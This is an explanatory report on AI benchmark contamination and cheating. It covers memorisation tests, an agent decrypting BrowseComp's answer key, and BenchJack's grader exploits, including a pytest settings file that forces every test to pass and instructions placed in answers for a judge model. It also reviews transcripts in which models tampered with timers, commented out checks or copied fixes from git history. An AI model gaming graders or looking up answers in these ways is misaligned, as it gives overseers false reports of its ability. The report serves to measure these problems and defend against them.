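The drop to newer issues from the same projects is stronger evidence that models have seen the answers than the drop to other projects, because knowing how a project arranges its files should help as much with its new issues as with its old ones. Reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, which makes the right file easier to guess, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because o3 also scored 13 points higher on older tasks outside Verified than on newer ones.

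In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They then measured what share of the five-token runs in the output matched the fix. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. On the newer issues, most models' output was also closer to the old, buggy function than to the corrected one, as one would expect if the models had seen the old code but not the fix.

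The researchers also showed each model the lines just before a change and asked it to continue. Each model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks, depending on the model. The researchers ran this test only on Verified, and some changes are short enough to guess, so it is hard to know how many of these matches came from memory.

Prathifkumar and colleagues used a stricter test that required a model to name every file the fix edits, given only the issue text. Claude 3.5 succeeded on 65% of Verified tasks and Claude 3.7 on 63%. On 50 tasks from September 2025, after both models' training data ended, they scored 12% and 8%. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the models were recalling the benchmark.

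The researchers' other results make the gap look less dramatic. Newer fixes may involve more files, which would make naming all of them harder whatever the model remembers. In an easier version of the test, the model saw a list of the project's files and had to pick at least one correct one. Claude 3.5 scored 84% on Verified, 74% on the September tasks and 87% on 109 tasks from January 2025, which are also newer than its training data. So the model could find the right area in code changes it had never seen, as long as it had the file names. Agents taking the real benchmark can list the files themselves, so remembering a path would save them a search but often would not decide whether they pass.

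### How many points exposure adds

To measure how much having seen a benchmark affects a model's score, a developer would have to train the same model again without the benchmark, which would cost about as much as building it did. A cheaper method is to compare scores on tasks from before and after the model's training data ends. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of Verified tasks and 17.3% of 110 newer ones. But the newer tasks may be harder, and a gap of almost 30 points is too large to attribute to memory without further evidence. OpenAI's comparison of old and new software flaws on ExploitBench has the same weakness.

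Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by disguising the old tasks. They had a model reword each issue, and they renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translates the names back when the agent runs a command, so the original tests still work. They also reordered the code within the files that the gold patch edits, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the bug was still there and the regression tests still passed.

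| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so Gemini's drop would probably be smaller on the whole benchmark.

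The new names caused most of the drop. On their own, they lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. That suggests the models rely considerably on knowing the project and little on the exact wording of an issue. Knowing Django is a real skill, though, and it benefits a customer who works with Django. It inflates a score only if readers use the score to judge how the agent would do on unfamiliar code.

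The disguise may also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A class that handles database queries is easier to find under the name `QuerySet` than under `LedgerSuite`, even for someone who has never seen the project. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same patch both times. The experiment capped each attempt at 250 actions, so some agents may have failed because they reached that limit.

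To check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, the researchers applied it to the 110 newer tasks, which GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training. The model's pass rate stayed at 17.3%, which supports their view that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder. But the evidence is weak, because they tested only one model and it passed only 19 tasks. If the disguise had cut passes by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have lost four or five, and chance could hide a difference that small.

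Developers can estimate the effect more easily by removing suspicious tasks and recalculating the score. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation before releasing Opus 4.7 and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that SWE-bench pass rates stayed about the same however strictly Anthropic filtered the tasks, and that Mythos Preview led at every setting. If many of the model's passes had come from memorised patches, its score should have fallen as the filter became stricter.

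Anthropic ran a similar check on CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, by writing new versions of the questions. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new ones. For MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images from many academic subjects, a large share of the images were in the training data. Equally hard substitutes were difficult to make, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card.

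Anthropic's results and the 6 to 14 points in the disguise experiment do not necessarily conflict. A filter for memorised patches won't catch an agent that uses its familiarity with Django to write its own fix, whereas changing the names removes that advantage. The models also differ, and three of the four that Chen and colleagues tested are small, cheap versions. For those models, I would not read the drop as the number of points gained from memorised answers, because it also includes honest familiarity with the projects and perhaps some confusion over names. It isn't a strict upper limit on those gains either, because a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can still use it when the names have changed.

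It is unclear whether the strongest current models have seen the answers. They solve almost every task in SWE-bench Pro V2, the repaired version of the benchmark, which stops agents from looking up solutions during the test. But Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions were public before the developers trained these models, and that their rules don't address memorisation.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

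Some benchmarks, such as OpenAI's 1,266-question BrowseComp, have to give agents web access because they test web search. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may come across the original dataset or pages that republish parts of it. A research paper that prints a sample question with its answer, or a copy of the dataset on a code-sharing site, would be enough to expose an answer. Finding such a page doesn't require an attempt to cheat, since a search for the question's wording may lead straight to it.

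Anthropic published BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected them on 6 March, after an improved detector flagged answers that the agent had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic had tested the model in two setups, one with a single agent doing all the searching and one with a lead agent assigning the work to several searching agents.

For the multi-agent version, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its list of blocked sites and reran those questions, and the agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single agent, the detector flagged 3 more answers than the original detector had. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each correction was three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points.

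The rerun is a rare measurement of how much exposure to the answers raised a score. Of the 11 answers that looked like cheating, the agents could find most without cheating. The result slightly favors the model because the rerun gave it a second try at those questions.

In at least one case, the model went looking for the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. Encryption keeps an agent from reading the answers by accident, and blocking sites keeps it from leaks the developer already knows about, but neither does much to stop an agent that recognises the test and sets out to find the key.

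Such cases have so far had little effect on the published scores that Anthropic has corrected. In February it also lowered Opus 4.6's result on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0%, after a better detector found three more instances of cheating. But these corrections cover only what the detectors caught, and in both cases Anthropic found the problem after publishing a score.

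## Deliberate attacks on graders

Even an agent that has decrypted BrowseComp's answer key has to submit the right answer to pass a question, but some other graders can be manipulated into passing an agent that has no answer. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked eight well-known benchmarks with an agent designed to score as high as possible without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 73% on OSWorld, about 98% on GAIA, roughly 100% on one other benchmark and 100% on the remaining five.

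In May, largely the same group published a bigger study, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It describes BenchJack, a tool that searches a benchmark for ways to cheat and then tries them. BenchJack attacked ten benchmarks, not including GAIA, got near-perfect scores on nine and reported 219 flaws. On OSWorld, it passed all 369 tasks, compared with 73% for the April attack, presumably because the attack had improved. A figure like 73% is therefore a minimum for the share of tasks that can be passed by cheating, since it depends on how hard somebody has tried.

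### One added file on SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues built their first example by hand in response to reports that a coding model called IQuest-Coder had copied fixes from project histories. Before running the hidden tests, the SWE-bench grader restores the known test files in case the agent's patch has changed them, but it leaves alone any new files the patch adds.

Many Python projects run their tests with pytest, which automatically loads a settings file if it finds one in the project. These files have legitimate uses, including changing how pytest reports results. A patch can therefore add a settings file that changes every result to "passed", so the grader receives a list of passes even though the bug is still there.

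The file is nine lines long and the same for every task. The agent does not need to know what the hidden tests check, or even to read the issue. Wang and colleagues report that the trick passes all 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, although elsewhere they write that it passes "almost all" tasks.

The grader mistakenly accepts results produced in an environment that the submission can alter. Hiding the tests doesn't help, because the attack changes only the reported results.

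### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

BenchJack guides a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, in these experiments) through three stages. The coding agent first identifies the official command that starts a run, the scoring code, the task files, and every point where the tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then checks for eight classes of flaw, with help from ordinary software tools that search code for risky commands. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit, looks at the tasks where the exploit failed, and tries to improve it.

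The exploit has to follow rules meant to separate reward hacking from harness-level cheating. It must run the benchmark through its official entry point, with the benchmark's default agent or a minimal one, and it may not alter the benchmark's code beforehand. It may use only information a model could see and actions a model could take during the test. Often a script stands in for the model and sends prepared replies, which the normal harness carries out. The coding agent then rereads its exploit to check that it follows the rules.

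That check seems to have been incomplete for WebArena, where the reported score of 812 out of 812 overstates what a model could do. The exploit tells the browser to open a file on the testing machine that contains the answers. A real agent could do this too, and it is enough for the 335 tasks that WebArena grades only by comparing text. But the stand-in script also intercepted the calls to WebArena's judging model and declared the answers correct, and a substitute website displayed the content that some other tasks check for. An agent under test controls neither the judge nor the website.

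The exploit for MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, is a milder case. BenchJack's instructions forbid the agent to download files, but the exploit downloads the original competition data and reconstructs the hidden answers from it. A real agent could have done the same, because MLE-bench gives it internet access.

### Eight classes of flaw

The table gives an example of each class. Three of the benchmarks have not appeared earlier in this report. SkillsBench tests coding skills, NetArena tests how well agents manage computer networks, and FrontierSWE consists of 17 very long programming tasks.

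| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | On SkillsBench, the agent can replace the program that will run the tests. |
| The answers are within reach | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers. |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | On AgentBench's database questions, an answer can contain commands that rewrite the grader. |
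| A judging model can mistake the answer for instructions | On WebArena, an answer can include a sentence telling the judge to mark it correct. |
| Text matching is too loose | On some WebArena tasks, an answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes. |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by giving up at once. |
| The grader trusts output that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance. |
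| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | AgentBench gives one of its containers control over the machine that hosts it. |

These classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench settings file to illustrate a shared environment, but their summary lists SWE-bench Verified under trusted output. Shared environments and trusted output were the most useful classes to an attacker, and each was a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks. Exploiting them requires no knowledge of the individual task, so one exploit can work on every task. None of the ten benchmarks was exploited mainly through instructions aimed at a judge or excessive permissions. But excessive permissions make other flaws worse, as on AgentBench, where an attacker who can run code in the grader could then take over the host machine.

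The ten exploits are stronger evidence than the 219 flaws. Each exploit ran and produced a score, whereas a coding agent reported the flaws after reading code, and many of them affect only one task. "Near-perfect" slightly overstates the result on SkillsBench, where the exploit passed 79 of 88 tasks and the other nine failed because of trouble loading the software. The one clear exception was AgentBench, which mixes several types of task. The exploit passed all 300 of its database tasks and none of the other 603.

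Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into 30 yes-or-no checks for benchmark developers. These checks treat the agent as a possible attacker, whereas Zhu and colleagues' earlier checklist covers whether a benchmark measures the right skill. One check is whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container, and another is whether an agent that returns nothing ever scores above zero. The second would have caught the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. Wang and colleagues also tell reviewers to consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input the grader reads.

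### Bugs and faulty designs

A second coding agent then tried to repair all ten benchmarks. Its patches stopped almost every original exploit, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it often found a new one.

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the first attack | Tasks passed by a new attack after patching |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
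| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

Some patches failed. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, the patched grader put a random code before and after the test output so that it would ignore fake results printed anywhere else. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, and it used them to replace the command shell, which launches the tests, with one that printed a fake pass between the two codes. On SkillsBench, the patched grader deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the new exploit padded its files with comments until they were above that size.

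Flaws like these are hard to patch because the agent can tamper with whatever the patch relies on. Fixing them requires a design in which the agent cannot reach the grader. WebArena's loose text matching, by contrast, is an ordinary bug. Developers can fix it by tightening the matching rule, which the agent cannot change.

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader's input came from a different user, process or container than the agent's. Isolation was not enough for MLE-bench, where patches moved the answers out of the agent's container but a new exploit matched row numbers in the test data to the original competition files, which are online.

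Coding benchmarks have a further difficulty because the tests have to run the agent's code inside the grading container, even if the agent itself never enters it. After SWE-bench Verified began rejecting patches that touched the known settings files, the new exploit put its code in an ordinary file that the project loads when testing starts. SWE-bench Pro made more extensive repairs, cutting off internet access and moving the software that reads the test results out of the container. The new attack failed on the 465 tasks in other languages but still passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks, because the submitted code could influence what the tests printed.

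The team then put AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of tasks that BenchJack could hack fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is encouraging, but the researchers had picked these four because they had held up best in the initial round. Zero also means only that BenchJack found no more hacks, and a stronger model or a patient human might still find some.

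A patch can also protect a grader from attack by making it fail every agent. To stop the agent from influencing both sides of the comparison, one OSWorld patch gives a zero on any task where the expected answer comes from the simulated computer, so an honest agent would also get zero. Wang and colleagues' repair process has an attacker and a defender but no third agent that attempts the tasks honestly after each patch.

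Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) added that third agent in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first tested KernelBench, a benchmark of fast programs for graphics chips, where all the tasks share one grader. Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, served as both attacker and defender. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 76% of attempts before the repairs and in none afterwards.

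On KernelBench, however, the researchers had saved money by checking each patch against a fixed reference solution instead of an agent. The final grader rejected every honest attempt because it blocked the standard way of submitting a program. The checks missed this because the reference solution did not use that method. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash relax the defences responsible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate returned to 98% while its attacks still failed.

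On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where an agent did test each patch, successful attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%. Its honest pass rate also fell considerably, from 76% to 65%. This second drop reproduces a fault that audits had already found in many coding tasks, where tests reject correct work.

Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the grader. One asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

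### From an exploit to a false score

An exploit shows that a score could be false. It makes a published score false only if a model found and used it during the test and nobody caught it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that models might struggle to come up with some of them.

BenchJack also has an advantage that an agent under test usually lacks, because it reads the grader's code. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to find shortcuts, but did not show them the graders. At least one model managed to cheat on 323 of the tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it was 13 of 89, or 15%, compared with nearly everything for BenchJack. (Wang and colleagues list 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in one table and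 241 in their detailed results, so the two studies may not have covered exactly the same set.)

One of the 323 tasks asks the agent to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. The models found three ways to cheat. One was to replace the program that reports the screen sizes with a script that prints the expected ones. A judging model separated the cheats from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 tasks by hand.

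KernelBench provides a more direct comparison. It rewards speed, measured as

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{submission}}}.$$

Slowing down the reference program raises this number, just as making the submission faster does. One attacker that could read the grader's code did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. On the same task, none of 49 attackers without the code found this method, although in principle the formula alone was enough to work it out.

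I think the 16% is a better guide than BenchJack's near-100% to what current models can do during a test, but it does not measure how often they cheat without being told to, because these models had instructions to cheat and most users give no such instruction. The figure could also be too low for future models, which may be better at finding shortcuts. Most of these benchmarks publish their graders' code, and descriptions of the exploits are now public too, so a model may have seen either in training or may find them online during the test.

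The published scores are some evidence that agents aren't using the most powerful exploits on every task. An agent that used the settings-file trick on every SWE-bench task would score close to 100%, far above most agents' reported scores. It would also leave the same odd file in every patch, which anyone with the patches could search for. Neither point rules out a model that cheats only on the few tasks it can't solve.

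Wang and colleagues argue that spontaneous reward hacking is already common. One of their examples is wrong. They say OpenAI's audit of Verified found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI mainly found tests that rejected correct ones. There is better evidence that models use available shortcuts. For example, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that, under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks involved cheating.

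### Why fix a flaw that nobody has used?

There are good reasons to fix known flaws in a grader before an agent exploits them, as software companies usually do with security holes. A repair protects every later run. The alternative, searching transcripts for cheating, has to be repeated for every run, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors missed reward hacking.

Another reason is that developers also use automatically graded tasks to train models, and a model rewarded for a shortcut will tend to use it again. A model is also more likely to find an exploit over many thousands of training attempts than in a single test. Zhong and colleagues also cite studies in which models that learned to hack rewards later misbehaved in other ways.

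Publishing these attacks gives instructions to anyone who wants to cheat a leaderboard. Wang and colleagues concede this but think that helping developers find flaws early does more good than harm. That seems right for flaws the developers can fix, but it is less clear when a benchmark's design is faulty, because the exploit may keep working long after publication.

Better graders will not stop every kind of cheating either. Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who controls the harness can give the model the answers, however secure the grader is. Hardening the grader therefore helps an honest company catch its own model cheating, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a dishonest company that reports scores from its own tests.

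### What maintainers have changed

Terminal-Bench has made the most thorough changes of the benchmarks discussed here. In April, after finding cheating among its leaderboard entries, it began requiring transcripts for every passing attempt. According to its *leaderboard integrity update*, a model judges these transcripts, attempts that involved reward hacking score zero, and the team removes any entry whose submitter gave the agent an unfair advantage. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. Version 2.1 then changed 26 tasks, some of them to make reward hacking harder, according to Harbor's release description.

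These steps left the shared container in place. On 15 May, Harbor (2026), whose software runs Terminal-Bench, introduced an option to grade in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off environment that receives only the files the task lists. But the grader can then no longer inspect programs that the agent left running, for example, so each task has to save everything the grader needs to a file.

Version 3.0 of the benchmark adopted separate containers for the agent and the grader. It was live by 23 July, according to *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0* (Romero Calvo, He and colleagues, 2026). Its review process also has an agent try to cheat on each proposed task before the task is accepted. According to Terminal-Bench, the separation prevents "many" kinds of reward hacking. The qualifier is appropriate because some of the submitted files are programs that a grader may have to run. Agents also still have internet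 access, though they are told not to look for solutions.

Saving the agent's files also lets the maintainers regrade old attempts after fixing a flaw in a grader, without paying to rerun the agents. The release notes for version 4.0 require regrading the affected results after any change to a grader, including one that removes a reward hack. Previously, a score obtained through a flaw could stay on a leaderboard after the flaw was fixed.

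Other maintainers have also repaired flaws that outsiders reported. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that agents on SWE-bench Pro could read the fixes in leftover project history. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes both Scale AI and the Harbor team as very responsive when the company reported the problem and proposed changes.

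## Cheating found in the records of real runs

Researchers read transcripts to find out whether agents and harnesses cheat in ordinary tests. But one benchmark can produce thousands of transcripts, some with hundreds of steps, so they now have language models do most of the reading.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, searched old transcripts from its own tests for cheating and published its method and results in December 2025. In their overview, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built. They distinguish two forms, solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, either on the web or in a file left in the test environment, so answers seen in training do not count. Grader gaming is reward hacking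 aimed at the grader.

An agent can cheat in either way without knowing that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* page explains that a looked-up answer makes the score misleading whether or not the model understood that lookups weren't allowed. Looked-up answers also put models that stick to the intended task at a disadvantage.

### How a model reviews a transcript

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes giving a reviewing model a rubric, the transcript, and background on the task. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, and includes a category for anything else. The transcript includes the instructions the agent received, and the background includes the grader's verdict and the intended solution.

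Three models review each transcript. Each model names any type of cheating it found, points to the relevant messages, explains its reasoning, gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and notes whether the cheating led directly to a pass. CAISI reports a case if the models' average confidence is at least 5. People checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI published it.

CAISI needed several rounds to get the rubric right. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but will never see cases the reviewers miss. CAISI found unclear rules by looking at where the three models disagreed. The reviewers also struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI started giving them the result.

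Knowing the intended solution helped the reviewers most on capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent has to break into a system and find a secret string called a flag. Puzzle designers hide flags in many odd places, and the reviewers mistook legitimate finds for cheating until CAISI gave them the official solutions. But a solution file that helps reviewers can also end up in a model's training data, so CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share such files only on request.

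### What CAISI found in its own tests

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | Searched the web for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the issue | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

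These are minimum rates, because the reviewers may have missed cases. They are also averages over several models, which hides some differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI examined one run per task by each of five models. All five cases in the table's third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini, or 1% of its runs, and both lookups came from o3.

In one of the o4-mini cases, a check in the program failed whenever two lists overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates. The agent instead disabled the check by commenting it out, and the tests passed. In one of the lookups, o3 wrote that it would download the real fix from GitHub for "a lesson".

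On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to send a server a specially built request that would trap it in an endless loop. Instead, it streamed random data to the server until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down. Several models found shortcuts in the same few tasks, and CAISI used only 15 tasks, so the 4.8% reflects those tasks more than the models' inclination to cheat.

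Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess flags on Cybench, some in most of their runs, and no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, which had no effect because the grader restores those files. Counting attempts therefore gives some evidence of how the models behave but can greatly overstate the effect on scores.

CAISI also found fault with its own instructions. It had never told agents not to look up flags on Cybench. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about a flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code a normal part of the job. It has since rewritten both sets of rules and now warns agents on CVE-Bench that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models.

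CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install software and visit approved sites. Epoch AI also cuts off network access on SWE-bench Verified and deletes any project history that postdates the issue. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether agents should have internet access, so CAISI learned that others ran it offline only by reading their published transcripts. Until then, evaluators had been publishing scores under the same benchmark name even though agents could access the answers in only some of the tests.

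### When the harness supplies the answer

In CAISI's examples, the model itself took the shortcut. The Meerkat study, published in April 2026, examined transcripts from public leaderboards and found cases where the harness was at fault.

The clearest example comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's test on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest for school students. For 107 of them, or 35%, the top entry's harness put a full solution in the model's prompt. The model did nothing wrong, since it could hardly avoid reading its prompt. A reviewer who checks only the agent's actions would miss the leaked solution, so the review has to cover the prompt as well.

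On Terminal-Bench 2, the top entry read the grader's files in 415 of 429 runs. This suggests that the harness was responsible, because a model choosing its own approach would probably not do the same thing in 97% of runs. Confirming this would require checking whether the harness told the model to open the files or opened them itself.

Another Terminal-Bench 2 entry scored 81.8%, but its score fell to about 71.7% when the researchers replaced the affected runs with runs from a clean harness. Replacing runs is fairer than counting them as failures, because the model gets credit for tasks it can solve without help. The estimate assumes that the clean harness is otherwise as good as the original. If it is worse at recovering from errors, for example, some of the ten-point drop reflects differences in engineering rather than cheating.

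These findings do not establish that anyone meant to cheat. A harness might retrieve solved problems as examples for the model and fail to exclude the problem the model is working on, without its developer knowing. A developer who wanted to cheat could build the same harness. The transcript usually cannot show whether the leak was deliberate, but the harness's code, its change history and the developer's messages might. Intent makes no difference to the score, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to ban a submitter.

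### IQuest-Coder and the leftover history

On 1 January 2026 IQuestLab, the AI research arm of the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, released a coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 and reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The model is fairly small, with 40 billion parameters, but it scored higher than much bigger ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within days, people who read the transcripts found that the agent had looked up answers. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* reports that it copied them from the project's commit history in 24.4% of its runs.

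Git, which most programmers use to track changes, stores a project's past versions in a hidden folder. In some versions of SWE-bench, this folder still contained changes made after the issue, including the fix. An agent could find the fix just by running `git log`, the standard command for listing changes.

The SWE-bench team already knew about the problem. One member described it on the discussion site Hacker News as "a classic bug", because the team had written code to hide later changes and wrongly believed it worked. Another suggested that nobody had noticed sooner because only recent models seemed to exploit it, perhaps as a result of reward hacking during training. The team fixed the bug, but IQuestLab had tested its model on old copies of the benchmark. According to aicybr's independent review, *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), the lab reran the test in the official environment and corrected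 the score to 76.2%. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives the same score.

The size of the correction is surprising. Assuming one run for each of the 500 tasks, the copying affected about

$$0.244 \times 500 = 122$$

runs, but the score fell by only

$$(0.814 - 0.762) \times 500 = 26$$

tasks. Some of the 122 runs may have failed anyway, and a rerun always changes a few results by chance. Even so, the agent could apparently solve many of the same tasks without the history. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it reran Claude Opus 4.6's flagged BrowseComp answers, and so did Dan and colleagues when they blocked GitHub on SWE-bench Pro. The share of runs with cheating is therefore a poor estimate of how many points the cheating added.

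IQuestLab had published its transcripts, and for that reason one commenter on Hacker News was inclined to believe that it had made an honest mistake. That seems reasonable, since a lab that meant to deceive people would be unlikely to publish the evidence. Another commenter replied that the researchers would have caught the problem immediately if they had looked at a single output. This is only a slight exaggeration. With copying in 24.4% of runs, ten transcripts picked at random would include at least one case with probability

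$$1 - (1 - 0.244)^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

If a type of cheating occurs in 0.2% of runs, as in CAISI's SWE-bench logs, reading ten transcripts would catch it only 2% of the time. A spot check is enough to find a broken test environment, but finding rare cheating requires reviewing nearly every run.

Clearing the history folder does not help if the agent can still get online. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. In June 2026, Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Partial blocks may not stop this either. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried other commands to get around this.

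### One set of runs, three scores

METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI models could pose catastrophic risks, found cheating in its own tests of early versions of o3, which it ran before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's April 2025 system card summarises the findings. METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all attempts, but much more often on some tasks. When asked to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

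At that rate METR could simply give the cheating attempts a score of zero. It estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning that the model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

By June 2026, the way cheating was counted mattered far more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats such attempts, as the table shows.

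| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. The IQuest-Coder rerun suggests that the first assumption is often wrong. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

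The highest time-horizon estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, whereas Anthropic's corrections for cheating on BrowseComp changed its scores by a quarter of a percentage point. This is partly because a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on a small number of very long tasks, so cheating on a few can change it a lot. BrowseComp's pass rate is much less sensitive because it covers 1,266 questions.

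METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so it judged Sol by the long-term trend in AI capabilities and by other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using a different setup could get a different rate for Sol.

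### Cheating attempts in Britain's cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a similar analysis in July 2026. Its tests also ask agents to find flags, and each test has rules about which systems the agent may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the agent broke a rule or went outside the task's scope in search of a shortcut. A monitoring model reviewed the runs, and AISI tested the monitor on cheating that people had already identified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models.

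| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the ranking of the three OpenAI models is unreliable if the other samples were similar in size. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suspects that training methods matter more.

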